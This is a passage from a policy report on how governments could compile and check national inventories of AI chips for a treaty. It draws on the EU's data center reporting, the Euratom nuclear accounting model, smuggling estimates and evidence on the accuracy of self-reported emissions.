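Operators calculate server capacity by adding up scores from SERT, a benchmark for rating servers' energy efficiency. They can look up a score by the part number of a server's central processor. The consultants who reviewed the first reports for the Commission warned that the indicator may not capture the performance of servers built around graphics processors such as the H100. Operators also had to include only servers installed after the rules took effect in June 2024.

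The power figure can mislead too, because it is a weighted average for the year. If a site with 10 MW of equipment adds 40 MW on October 1, its operator reports about 20 MW, although 50 MW is installed on December 31. An operator that can't determine the installed power may instead report the maximum load the building can support. The two figures could differ greatly in a half-empty building, though the operator has to state which one it used.

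The Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the whole Union. The highest size category is "above 10 MW", so readers can't tell a 12 MW site from a 500 MW campus. Commission officials can see the entries for all sites, while national officials can see only those for sites in their own country. Both must keep these entries confidential.

### How the first rounds went

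The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counts 770 sites that had reported by June 20, 2025, nine months after the deadline, compared with an estimated 2,199 data centers in the EU. The consultants, from EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute, had no usable data from Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia. Five other countries had only one or two reporting sites each.

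| Country | Estimated sites | Reporting sites | Share | Reporting sites above 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 22 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 1 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 3 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 1 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 4 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 2 |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 55 |

The 35 percent is not a compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 includes data centers too small to have to report. That estimate also comes largely from a website where operators list their sites voluntarily. The 770 include small sites too, some of which reported because German law sets a lower threshold of 300 kW. One table in the assessment lists 608 reporting sites above 500 kW, while the breakdown by size adds up to 597. The 608 would be 55 percent of the sites obliged to report if half of the 2,199 are above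 500 kW, and 28 percent if nearly all of them are. Company data centers missing from the website would lower the rate.

Nobody can calculate the true reporting rate, because no member state could tell the consultants how many data centers it had, and the national authorities had no full list of who was required to report. Even Germany's 73 percent depends on the estimated number of sites. Another source the consultants cite lists 529 German sites, which would lower the rate to 63 percent.

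Some of the problems were typical of a new system. Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, Ireland struggled to set up a way to collect it, and operators had trouble uploading many reports at once. Others will be harder to fix. More than half of the reporting sites were colocation data centers, where customers install their own servers in rented space. The landlord often has no access to data about those servers, or has signed a contract not to share it. A compute registry that relied on landlords for data would have the same problem.

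The reports that did arrive contained many errors. The consultants checked whether each site's figures fell within plausible ranges and judged the data from 76.8 percent of the reporting sites reliable. For 183 sites, the reported energy use was inconsistent with the reported power, often because the equipment would have had to run at full load for more hours than there are in a year. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute said no clear picture of energy consumption had emerged, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

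The figure for average installed IT power shows how much a few errors can distort the data. The assessment puts it at 17.1 MW per site, but IT equipment drew an average of only 1.8 MW per site, and the median site had 1.3 MW installed. Multiplying the average by the number of sites with a valid figure gives about 12,000 MW, more than the 10,539 MW that an industry association counted for all of Europe in 2023, as Enlit World reported in *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. The most likely explanation is that someone entered watts instead of kilowatts. A single 10 MW site entered that way would add almost 10,000 MW to the total. In a national declaration, such a mistake could look like a huge undisclosed build-up or hide a real one.

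The second round brought only modest progress in the Netherlands, the first country to publish its results. The number of reporting sites rose by 24, to 104, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), while outside estimates of the country's total number of sites ranged from 184 to 289. Operators of 27 percent of the reporting sites, with 48 percent of the floor space, did not report their energy use. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round across the EU.

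An AI compute registry might do better, because the owners of the largest clusters are few and well known, and they know what chips they bought. But the gaps in the EU database extended to major data center locations. Ireland and Sweden had 25 reporting sites between them out of an estimated 226. The EU's experience suggests that a government should compile its list of likely holders before the first deadline and should not expect a complete count from the first round or two.

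### Planned repairs to the database

The Commission wants to use the reports to give each data center a public label, graded from A to G for energy and water efficiency. It published a first draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), in March 2026 and a revised draft in July. The final text followed on September 21. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to examine it before it could take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

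Under the March draft, the database would warn operators about implausible entries as they typed them, which should catch most entries that confuse watts with kilowatts. Each member state would have to indicate by August 15 whether reporting in its territory was complete. That would make a national office responsible for any gaps, but the office would still need a list of sites to know whether reporting was complete.

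The labels could help with completeness too. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), also from March, each label would give the site's name, operator, location and size category. Local residents, journalists or foreign governments who knew of a large data center without a label could ask why it had none. Sites that serve only defense and civil protection would be exempt, so a missing label would not prove a violation.

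Another change in the March draft would make the records less useful for counting compute. Operators would give the site's statistical region instead of its municipality, so an inspector would have a larger area to search. The draft would leave the server benchmark unchanged. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, lists partial certification or auditing of the reported data only as an option for a review due by the end of 2028.

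Like the planned American survey, the database would be too slow for quarterly updates. The operator of a cluster that started in January 2026 would report it by May 15, 2027, and the member state would confirm its national data by August 15.

### The AI Act registers models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a reporting duty based on compute, but the duty applies to models. If a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation that covers the operations used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

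Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s in Texas, which takes about 23 days at half the chips' peak 16-bit speed. If the developer offers the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission, even though none of the hardware is in the EU. A cloud provider with 100,000 H100s in Finland doesn't have to notify the Commission if it only rents them out.

Officials also can't tell from the number of operations how many chips the developer has. The developer could have reached the same total with 2,500 H100s in 94 days. Officials could estimate the size of the cluster by dividing the operations by the training time in the documentation, but they still wouldn't know where the cluster was, who owned it, or what it had been used for since the run ended. The notifications could help a treaty body check limits on training runs, but would give it at most a lead to follow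 up when counting hardware.

### Proposals that could add to the count

None of the EU's main data center plans has the stated purpose of creating a register of AI chips. The table separates existing law from measures still under way in autumn 2026.

| Measure | Status | Information relevant to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Data center database | In force since 2024 | IT power and energy use of sites from 500 kW |
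| AI Act notifications | In force; duties apply since August 2025 | Operations used to train the largest models |
| Rating rules | Published in September 2026, subject to scrutiny; first labels due in August 2027 | Public name, operator, region and size category of each site |
| Minimum performance standards | Consultation until December 14, 2026; proposal planned for spring 2027 | Would depend on better data about energy and water |
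| Cloud and AI Development Act | Commission proposal | Aims to speed up construction and expand capacity |

The Cloud and AI Development Act would be the most natural place for a compute inventory. The European Commission (2026) wants to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, spread it across the member states, and simplify the rules for building it. Officials need to know the current capacity to track that growth, but they could measure it in megawatts instead of chips. The efficiency ratings that Linklaters expects them to use under the Act also contain no chip counts. Parliament and the Council could add a duty to report chips while they negotiate the law.

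The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) sets out the timetable for a data center efficiency package that includes the rating rules and the planned minimum standards. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, opposes minimum standards for now, arguing in its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) that officials lack robust data from several reporting rounds. That is a fair point given the state of the first round, but it also means that operators who dislike the standards benefit when the industry reports badly. The same could happen with a compute registry if governments planned to use it to set limits.

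In November 2025, the Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. It would have given the AI Office more supervisory power but would not have created a register of chips or clusters.

AI gigafactories are publicly supported sites that the Commission has described as holding about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Public funders can make a chip count and regular updates a condition of their support, which is simpler than passing a new law for the whole industry. These conditions would cover some of the largest clusters in Europe, but none that companies build with their own money.

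### Would the Union or its members declare?

The EU could join an AI treaty alongside its member states, as it has joined many other agreements. Someone would then have to decide who submits the declarations. The Commission is the only office with access to every entry in the data center database, and it could convert them all to the same units. If each country had prepared its own declaration from the first round of data, six would have had nothing usable to submit.

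The member states control the police, the planning offices and the armed forces. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each state, so the Commission could hardly demand a list of the chips in a French military data center. A declaration that the Commission compiled alone would leave out such sites.

Nuclear accounting offers a working model. Under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has the same members as the EU, operators of civil nuclear plants send their accounts of nuclear material directly to the Commission. The Commission checks the accounts, sends its own inspectors, and reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so member states do not each file accounts of the same material. The agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and the member states without nuclear weapons has been in force since 1977. France, which has nuclear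 weapons, has a separate agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. The Euratom treaty excludes material for defense needs from the Commission's checks.

Euratom works partly because the Commission has power over the operators. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can withdraw its nuclear material or, together with the member state, put the company under outside administration for up to four months. The 2024 data center regulation gives the Commission no similar powers. The Commission has access to the reports but no inspectors to check them, and the directive leaves penalties to the member states.

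The most workable arrangement for compute would probably follow Euratom's. Operators would report civil hardware directly to the Commission, which would declare it separately for each country, and member states would declare whatever military and intelligence hardware the treaty covered. This would require a new EU law that created a duty to report chips and a right to inspect them. The treaty would also have to specify who was responsible for an omission. Otherwise the Commission could blame a member state for failing to find a cluster, the member state could reply that the Commission was supposed to collect the reports, and the other parties to the treaty would have nobody to hold to account.

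## Compiling and checking a national inventory

The OECD, a forum of mostly rich countries, reported in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) that no country had sufficient data on its own AI compute. It found no standard way to measure AI compute and wanted governments to count AI hardware separately from general-purpose computers.

The OECD's 2025 working paper *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* counted the regions where large cloud providers offer AI chips. The OECD now queries the public interfaces of seven providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, to see which chip models customers can rent in each "availability zone", a location with one or more data centers. It found that providers don't disclose chip quantities this way, so it puts a zone with eight H100s in the same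 top tier as a zone with 50,000. The data still exclude Huawei, CoreWeave and Oracle, as well as chips that companies keep for their own use. A government can use these figures to find out which clouds operate on its territory, but it still has to count the chips itself.

### Drawing up the list of filers

A new registry office should start by listing everyone who may have to report. The European Union skipped this step and still can't calculate its reporting rate. The largest owners are easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The rest is spread across many smaller cloud providers, companies that run their own models, national laboratories and Chinese firms.

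To find smaller owners of AI chips, the office can merge the customer lists of chip and server suppliers with the utilities' lists of large electricity users. It then writes to every name and asks for either a filing or a nil return, so officials can tell a company with no chips from one that ignored the letter. All filings should describe holdings on the same day, so that a cluster moved between two sites isn't counted twice or missed.

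### The stock-and-flow identity

Adding up the filings gives a total but no sign of what is missing from it. For that the office needs a second total from other records, which it can calculate with the identity that accountants use for any inventory:

**opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements − losses = closing stock**

Each term counts chips physically in the country, whoever owns them, so a sale between two domestic companies does not change the inventory. Retirements need proof of destruction, or an owner could report a working chip as retired.

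In the first year there is no opening stock, so the office can either take a census or add up everything that ever entered the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the second method for China, adding legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and cloud access, though a territorial inventory would leave out rented chips that are abroad. It estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A range that wide is of little use as an opening balance, so a census is worth the trouble. Any mistake in the census will carry over into every later year until someone corrects it.

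A hypothetical country starts the year with 310,000 chips. Its factories make 20,000, customs officers record 215,000 imports and 25,000 exports, and owners retire 17,000 and lose 3,000 to fire and theft. The closing stock should be 500,000, but the filings add up to 452,000. The table shows how the office investigates the difference.

| Step | Stock from the identity | Chips in filings | Difference |
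|---|---|---|---|
| First totals | 500,000 | 452,000 | 48,000 |
| Remove 12,000 chips that a cloud provider and a leasing company both reported | 500,000 | 440,000 | 60,000 |
| Add 26,000 chips from late filings | 500,000 | 466,000 | 34,000 |
| Remove 14,000 gaming cards that importers had declared as AI chips | 486,000 | 466,000 | 20,000 |
| Add 12,000 chips at a site that an operator had left out | 486,000 | 478,000 | 8,000 |

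Double counting made the original difference look smaller than it was, so an office searching for 48,000 chips would have stopped too early. Serial numbers are the best protection against it. Even specialists double-count. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

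Late filing is usually innocent but can produce the largest gaps, because the amount of hardware is growing so fast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a country's total compute grew at that rate, a three-month-old figure would miss 20 percent of the current total, and a year-old one would miss 60 percent.

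Misclassified imports can raise or lower the total. The gaming cards in the example raised it. AI chips that an importer declares as something else would lower it, and if the buyer also fails to file, the two totals will agree even though both omit those chips.

Only the 12,000 chips at the unreported site are a proven omission. The office would need evidence of that omission, such as a supplier's delivery note with the site's address, before it accused the operator. The operator may have forgotten to report a building it had recently acquired.

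### What the independent records can reveal

The identity is only as good as the records that go into it, and no single record covers all of it.

| Record | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers' sales | Models, quantities and first buyers; the best test of completeness | The first buyer may resell the chips |
| Customs data | Imports, exports and the companies behind them | Broad product codes and false declarations |
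| Grid connections | Large sites whose owners never filed | Cannot distinguish AI chips from other equipment; misses on-site generation |
| Building permits | Addresses and developers, often before any chips arrive | Building plans may change; a small cluster in an old building may need no permit |
| Company accounts | Spending on equipment, as a check on large owners | Totals in money, often for several countries at once; private firms publish little |
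| Satellite images | New buildings and their cooling equipment | Unreliable below about 10 MW; cannot show what is in the racks |

Sales records deserve the most effort because so few companies have to supply them. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Following a chip after its first sale is harder. Nvidia and its competitors often deliver to a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI also notes that a cluster may start up weeks or months after its chips are delivered. The office should therefore also ask the assemblers for records of their shipments, with serial numbers.

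Customs data covers almost every legal shipment but describes the goods badly. Nvidia classifies its AI servers and chips under codes that also cover ordinary computers and their parts. Tom's Hardware could not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops using those codes alone. A registry could ask for a separate tariff code for AI chips, or require the model number on every import declaration.

Neither would stop a deliberate lie. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers declared as "computer components" (*Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, The Straits Times, 2026). In October they intercepted another $12.2 million of servers, declared as electric components (*Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, Fortune, 2026). If each of the 72 servers held eight chips, the June shipment contained 576 chips, 36 times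 the lowest reporting threshold anyone has proposed.

Officials can catch some false declarations by comparing their own trade figures with a trading partner's. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because customs figures can also differ when, for example, one office records where goods were made and the other records where they last changed ships. But a gap that large is a good reason to ask for the shipping documents. Any two states with honest customs offices could make this comparison each quarter.

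Procurement records and company registers are better for building individual cases than for estimating totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS regards these figures as almost certain undercounts.

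### Site visits and the published error

Visits are expensive, so the office should reserve them for large sites, sites with unexplained differences and a random selection of the rest. Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips and 5 percent of them are missing. If inspectors pick 59 serial numbers at random from the filing and look for those chips, they have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. To detect a 1 percent shortfall with the same confidence, they would need to look for about 300.

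Looking for registered chips in the racks tests whether the filing is correct. To test whether it is complete, inspectors should also pick racks at random and look up their chips in the registry. Neither method will find an undeclared building.

In the invented country, 8,000 chips remain unexplained, which nuclear inspectors would call material unaccounted for. Whether this gap is significant depends on the errors in the other figures. Suppose the census was accurate to within 3 percent (9,300 chips), the corrected import figure to within 5 percent (10,050), exports to within 10 percent (2,500), retirements to within 20 percent (3,400), losses to within 50 percent (1,500) and production to within 2 percent (400). If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 14,000 chips. The 8,000 unexplained chips are well within that, so the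 office can't tell whether any are missing.

The office should publish the 478,000 chips in the corrected filings, the 486,000 given by the identity, and the error of about 14,000 on the second figure. The range will be wider if some errors have a common cause, such as a customs broker who misdescribes both imports and exports.

An error of 3 percent would be excellent for most economic statistics but far too large for some of the proposed treaties. If the 8,000 chips were H100s in one undeclared cluster, they would need about a day and a half to reach the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues would prohibit, and nearly five months to reach 10^26, at the training speed Scher and colleagues assume. The identity can therefore support a treaty about national capacity or very large training runs, but a treaty with a low limit would depend on serial numbers and on knowing where each chip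 went.

### What outsiders can already count

Epoch AI's databases are a useful minimum standard for a registry. Its catalog of large AI data centers included more than 60 sites in July 2026, as Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Their combined capacity was about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. The catalog includes sites under construction, so Epoch AI could place only a smaller share at working sites. Only three of the sites were in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on AI clusters as lower bounds.

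The database of chip owners covers far more hardware but doesn't track where it is. Epoch AI estimates total sales from earnings reports, analysts and the press, then divides them among owners. It runs a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and publishes the median, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as its range. It counts chips that OpenAI or Anthropic rent as the cloud provider's, which avoids one kind of double counting. It leaves out unsold stock. Some figures have no range because Epoch AI has no probabilistic model for them, not because they are the most certain.

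In October 2026 Epoch AI added an explorer of chip imports, based on customs records and domestic production. According to the explorer, 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. China's share by number of chips is about 18 percent, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's two shares imply that the average chip there is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

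A registry office would improve on this mainly by providing better data on where compute is located. Its advantage may be smaller for data on ownership, at least for the largest companies, whose purchases analysts already follow closely.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (measured by 8-bit speed) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all compute in China.

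Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted the total for weak or false allegations and scaled it up for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year and added an allowance for buyers who bypassed dealers, which gave 700,000.

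| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 chips | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 H100-equivalents | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The table gives the figures from Epoch AI's own comparison. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, rounds its median to 140,000 chips and describes its estimate as an extrapolation from known cases. The three estimates are not independent, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS. The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI took guidance from tax evasion and corporate fraud, and at a rate of 10 percent instead of 80 the total would be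 several times higher. It seems safe to say that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but the median deserves little weight.

### What smuggling does to two inventories

Suppose smugglers took the 8,000 unexplained chips from the invented country to a neighbor. The first country recorded the chips as imports but not as exports, so the total from the identity still includes them. Its filings fall short of that total, which at least gives officials a gap to investigate. The neighbor recorded no imports, and the new owners file nothing. Its two totals match, so its inventory looks more accurate than the first country's even though it omits 8,000 chips.

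If the first country declares the stock it calculates from the identity, it will count smuggled chips that are no longer there. If it instead declares the total from owners' filings, neither country's declaration will include them. A dishonest owner could also keep filing for chips it had already sold to the smugglers. The first country's totals would then match too, and only a visit would reveal that the chips were gone.

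Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from 2023 to late 2025, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equal to about 86,000, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none was smuggled. With a registry, Malaysia could have asked Megaspeed for the processors' serial numbers.

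Chips that are legally in transit can be just as hard to assign. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. China's main statistical survey of computing covers only the mainland, and no operator has these chips in a cluster. Warehouse owners and distributors should therefore have their own duty to report.

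Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so officials there could require dealers to report every sale without asking how the chips entered the country. It is less clear whether they would share those records with a treaty body that includes the United States.

### Staff, money and legal powers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security is the nearest existing model for a registry office. In fiscal year 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees to enforce export controls on everything from machine tools to missile parts. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, making a crackdown on chip smuggling almost impossible.

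A country can count the chips within its borders more easily than it can track chips abroad. The rough estimate below is for the invented country and assumes that 130 operators file every quarter for a total of 300 sites.

| Work | Basis | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reading filings | 520 a year at 6 hours each | 2 |
| Matching records and querying differences | Analysts with customs, accounting and supply chain experience | 6 |
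| Site visits | 80 a year, 3 people for 4 days each, including travel and reports | 5 |
| Secure database | Engineers and security staff | 5 |
| Legal work and enforcement | Lawyers and investigators | 4 |
| Management and help for filers | | 3 |

At the bureau's average cost, these 25 people would need about $8 million a year. The chips they track would cost about $15 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. The first year would be more expensive because of the census. An American office would be several times larger. It would need nearly 30 inspectors, working at the same pace, to visit a third of the 1,400 sites that the Energy Information Administration expects to survey. Even with 100 staff, it would be about a sixth of the bureau's size. Private auditors could take over some visits, as they do for emissions reports.

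Hiring may be harder than finding the money. An inspector has to recognize a chip model inside a server and read a network diagram, and people who can do that earn far more in industry. Analysts with customs experience should be easier to find, since governments already employ them.

Few existing offices have all the legal powers needed to run a registry. The registry must be able to demand records from suppliers, landlords and utilities as well as operators. It needs access to customs and tax files held by other agencies, including some that those agencies promised to use only for statistics or tax. Inspectors need a right of entry at short notice, backed by substantial fines. In the United States, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found it hard to collect detailed data even on smuggling under existing laws.

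### States with few data centers

Most countries would need much less than this. A government with four data centers on its territory could list the possible filers in an afternoon, and three or four officials in its telecommunications or energy ministry could keep the registry alongside their other work. They could use the treaty body's software and call on inspectors shared with neighboring countries.

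Small states are more likely to have trouble with foreign owners. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply chain companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies occupy nine positions in the chain, but only one is filled on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, while four are filled on Vietnamese territory. A government in Vietnam's position may have to get its data from a local subsidiary whose records are kept abroad. The simplest solution is to make a named local representative responsible for the filing before the site is connected to the grid, when a small state has the most leverage over a large company.

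A country with hardly any AI data centers can still matter as a transit point for chips. Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 for shipments of AI chips of US origin, under American pressure, and the two seizures in 2026 show that its officers inspect cargo. A poorer state on the same trade routes may have no one who can recognize an AI server. Training a few customs officers there and giving them a quick way to check serial numbers with the manufacturer would probably improve every country's inventory more than a registry of the state's own few clusters would.

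## Accuracy of self-reported data: emissions

No government has run a registry of AI chips long enough to learn how often owners' filings are wrong. But governments have collected emissions reports from factories and power stations for decades, and researchers have checked some of the reports against independent measurements.

Emissions data reach a treaty body by a similar route. Companies report their emissions or fuel use to a national agency, which combines these reports with its own calculations to produce a national inventory. The state then submits the inventory to the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Many of the calculations multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, a standard estimate of emissions per unit of that activity, such as the methane that an average gas well leaks in a year. Expert reviewers examine the methods and look for gaps,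 but they don't take measurements at factories or wells. A company's mistake or an inaccurate emission factor can therefore go unnoticed at every stage.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether audits make company reports more truthful comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new audit system. The rest, the control group, kept the old one, in which plants chose and paid their own auditors.

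Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Control plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, too little to cover all the required samples at most plants. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to these "backchecks" earned more.

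The old system produced largely useless information. In the control group, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, they reported 73 percent of control plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but backchecks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

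The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. That average depends partly on extremely high readings at a few control plants, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap extreme readings. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

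Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same result. The regulator had also cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial, so an honest report of high pollution could be expensive for the owner.

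The new system gave auditors better incentives and made their reports more accurate, but it made no significant difference to how many plants submitted one. In each year of the trial, about 30 percent of plants submitted no audit report. This result is less prominent than the gain in accuracy, but it matters at least as much for a registry. Some of these plants had closed, and others disputed that the duty applied to them. The regulator had no definitive list of the plants that had to file.

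A compute registry could adopt the same design at little cost. The registry office would assign the auditors, operators would pay for the audits through a common fund, and a second team would recount the chips at a randomly chosen fifth of the sites. The registry would still need a separate way to find operators that never filed.

### Methane from US oil and gas

Methane is harder to report accurately because companies often don't know how much is leaking. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies heavily on emission factors to estimate methane emissions. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) used measurements from an aircraft with an imaging spectrometer, flown over 12 oil and gas basins between June and October 2023. The areas covered account for 70 percent of onshore production in the contiguous United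 States. The paper estimated that oil and gas operations there emit 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year, about five times EPA's figure for the same areas.

The national total is probably off by less than a factor of five. EPA's inventory puts onshore oil and gas emissions at 7.7 million tonnes, with only 1.6 million from the measured areas. It attributes the other 6.1 million to areas with just 30 percent of production. If EPA is right about those areas, the true national total is about 14 million tonnes, or 1.8 times the official figure. If they instead emit as much per unit of production as the measured areas, the total is about 11.3 million, or 1.5 times the official figure. The inventory is therefore much less accurate about where the methane comes from than about the total amount. Inspectors relying on a compute declaration with the same flaw could go to the wrong places even if its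 total were plausible.

MacKay and colleagues suspect that the factors don't suit every basin. The share of gas lost ranged from less than 1 percent in the Appalachian basin to over 7 percent in two basins with many old, low-producing wells. The comparison is imperfect because each flight measured about two hours of daytime emissions and the inventory was for 2020. But changes between 2020 and 2023 are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and other measurements agree with those from the flights.

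The newest results come from MethaneSAT, a satellite that the Environmental Defense Fund, Harvard University and others launched in 2024. *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins* (Williams, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) reports four times as much oil and gas methane as EPA's inventory does in the Permian and Eagle Ford basins, and twice as much in California's San Joaquin. The aircraft and satellite studies share many authors, so they are not fully independent, but recent Permian estimates from a different satellite are similar. The Permian result prompted Senator Sheldon Whitehouse to open an investigation in March 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Senator Launches Investigation Into Methane Pollution in the Permian Basin*.

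Emission factors can also overstate emissions. Across 45 regions worldwide, MethaneSAT measured 50 percent more oil and gas methane than the inventories contain, but in basins that produce mostly oil it measured 30 percent less. Errors in both directions suggest that poor estimates are a large part of the problem, since companies that wanted to look clean would have no reason to overstate their emissions.

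### China's coal revision

Coal is much easier to measure than leaking gas, because people weigh and sell it. Even so, in 2015 China's National Bureau of Statistics raised its figure for 2012 coal consumption by 17 percent, from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* reports that the bureau attributed the change to an economic census that had gathered better data from small and medium-sized firms.

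EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) found that the bureau had raised its figures for coal consumption from 2000 to 2013 by up to 14 percent, measured by energy content, and for production by up to 7 percent. This suggests that producers' records were more accurate than users' records, which is a good argument for checking chip owners' filings against suppliers' sales. EIA also pointed to a long-standing warning sign, that China's national totals did not match the sum of its provincial reports.

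Dialogue Earth doubts that Beijing hid the coal on purpose. The same revision raised the figure for non-fossil energy by an even larger percentage, and a government trying to look green would hardly have understated that. The article suggests that owners of small steel mills and coal mines built them without approval and then failed to report their energy use properly. That would largely clear the central government but not the owners, and foreign governments that saw only the national total could not have told which was responsible.

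Analysts outside China had meanwhile used the Chinese figures in their own estimates. Preliminary statistics showed that China's coal consumption fell 2.9 percent in 2014. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew report in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that the International Energy Agency used that figure to estimate an unprecedented 0.2 percent fall in global emissions. The US Energy Information Administration calculated that China's coal consumption, measured by energy content, had been essentially flat.

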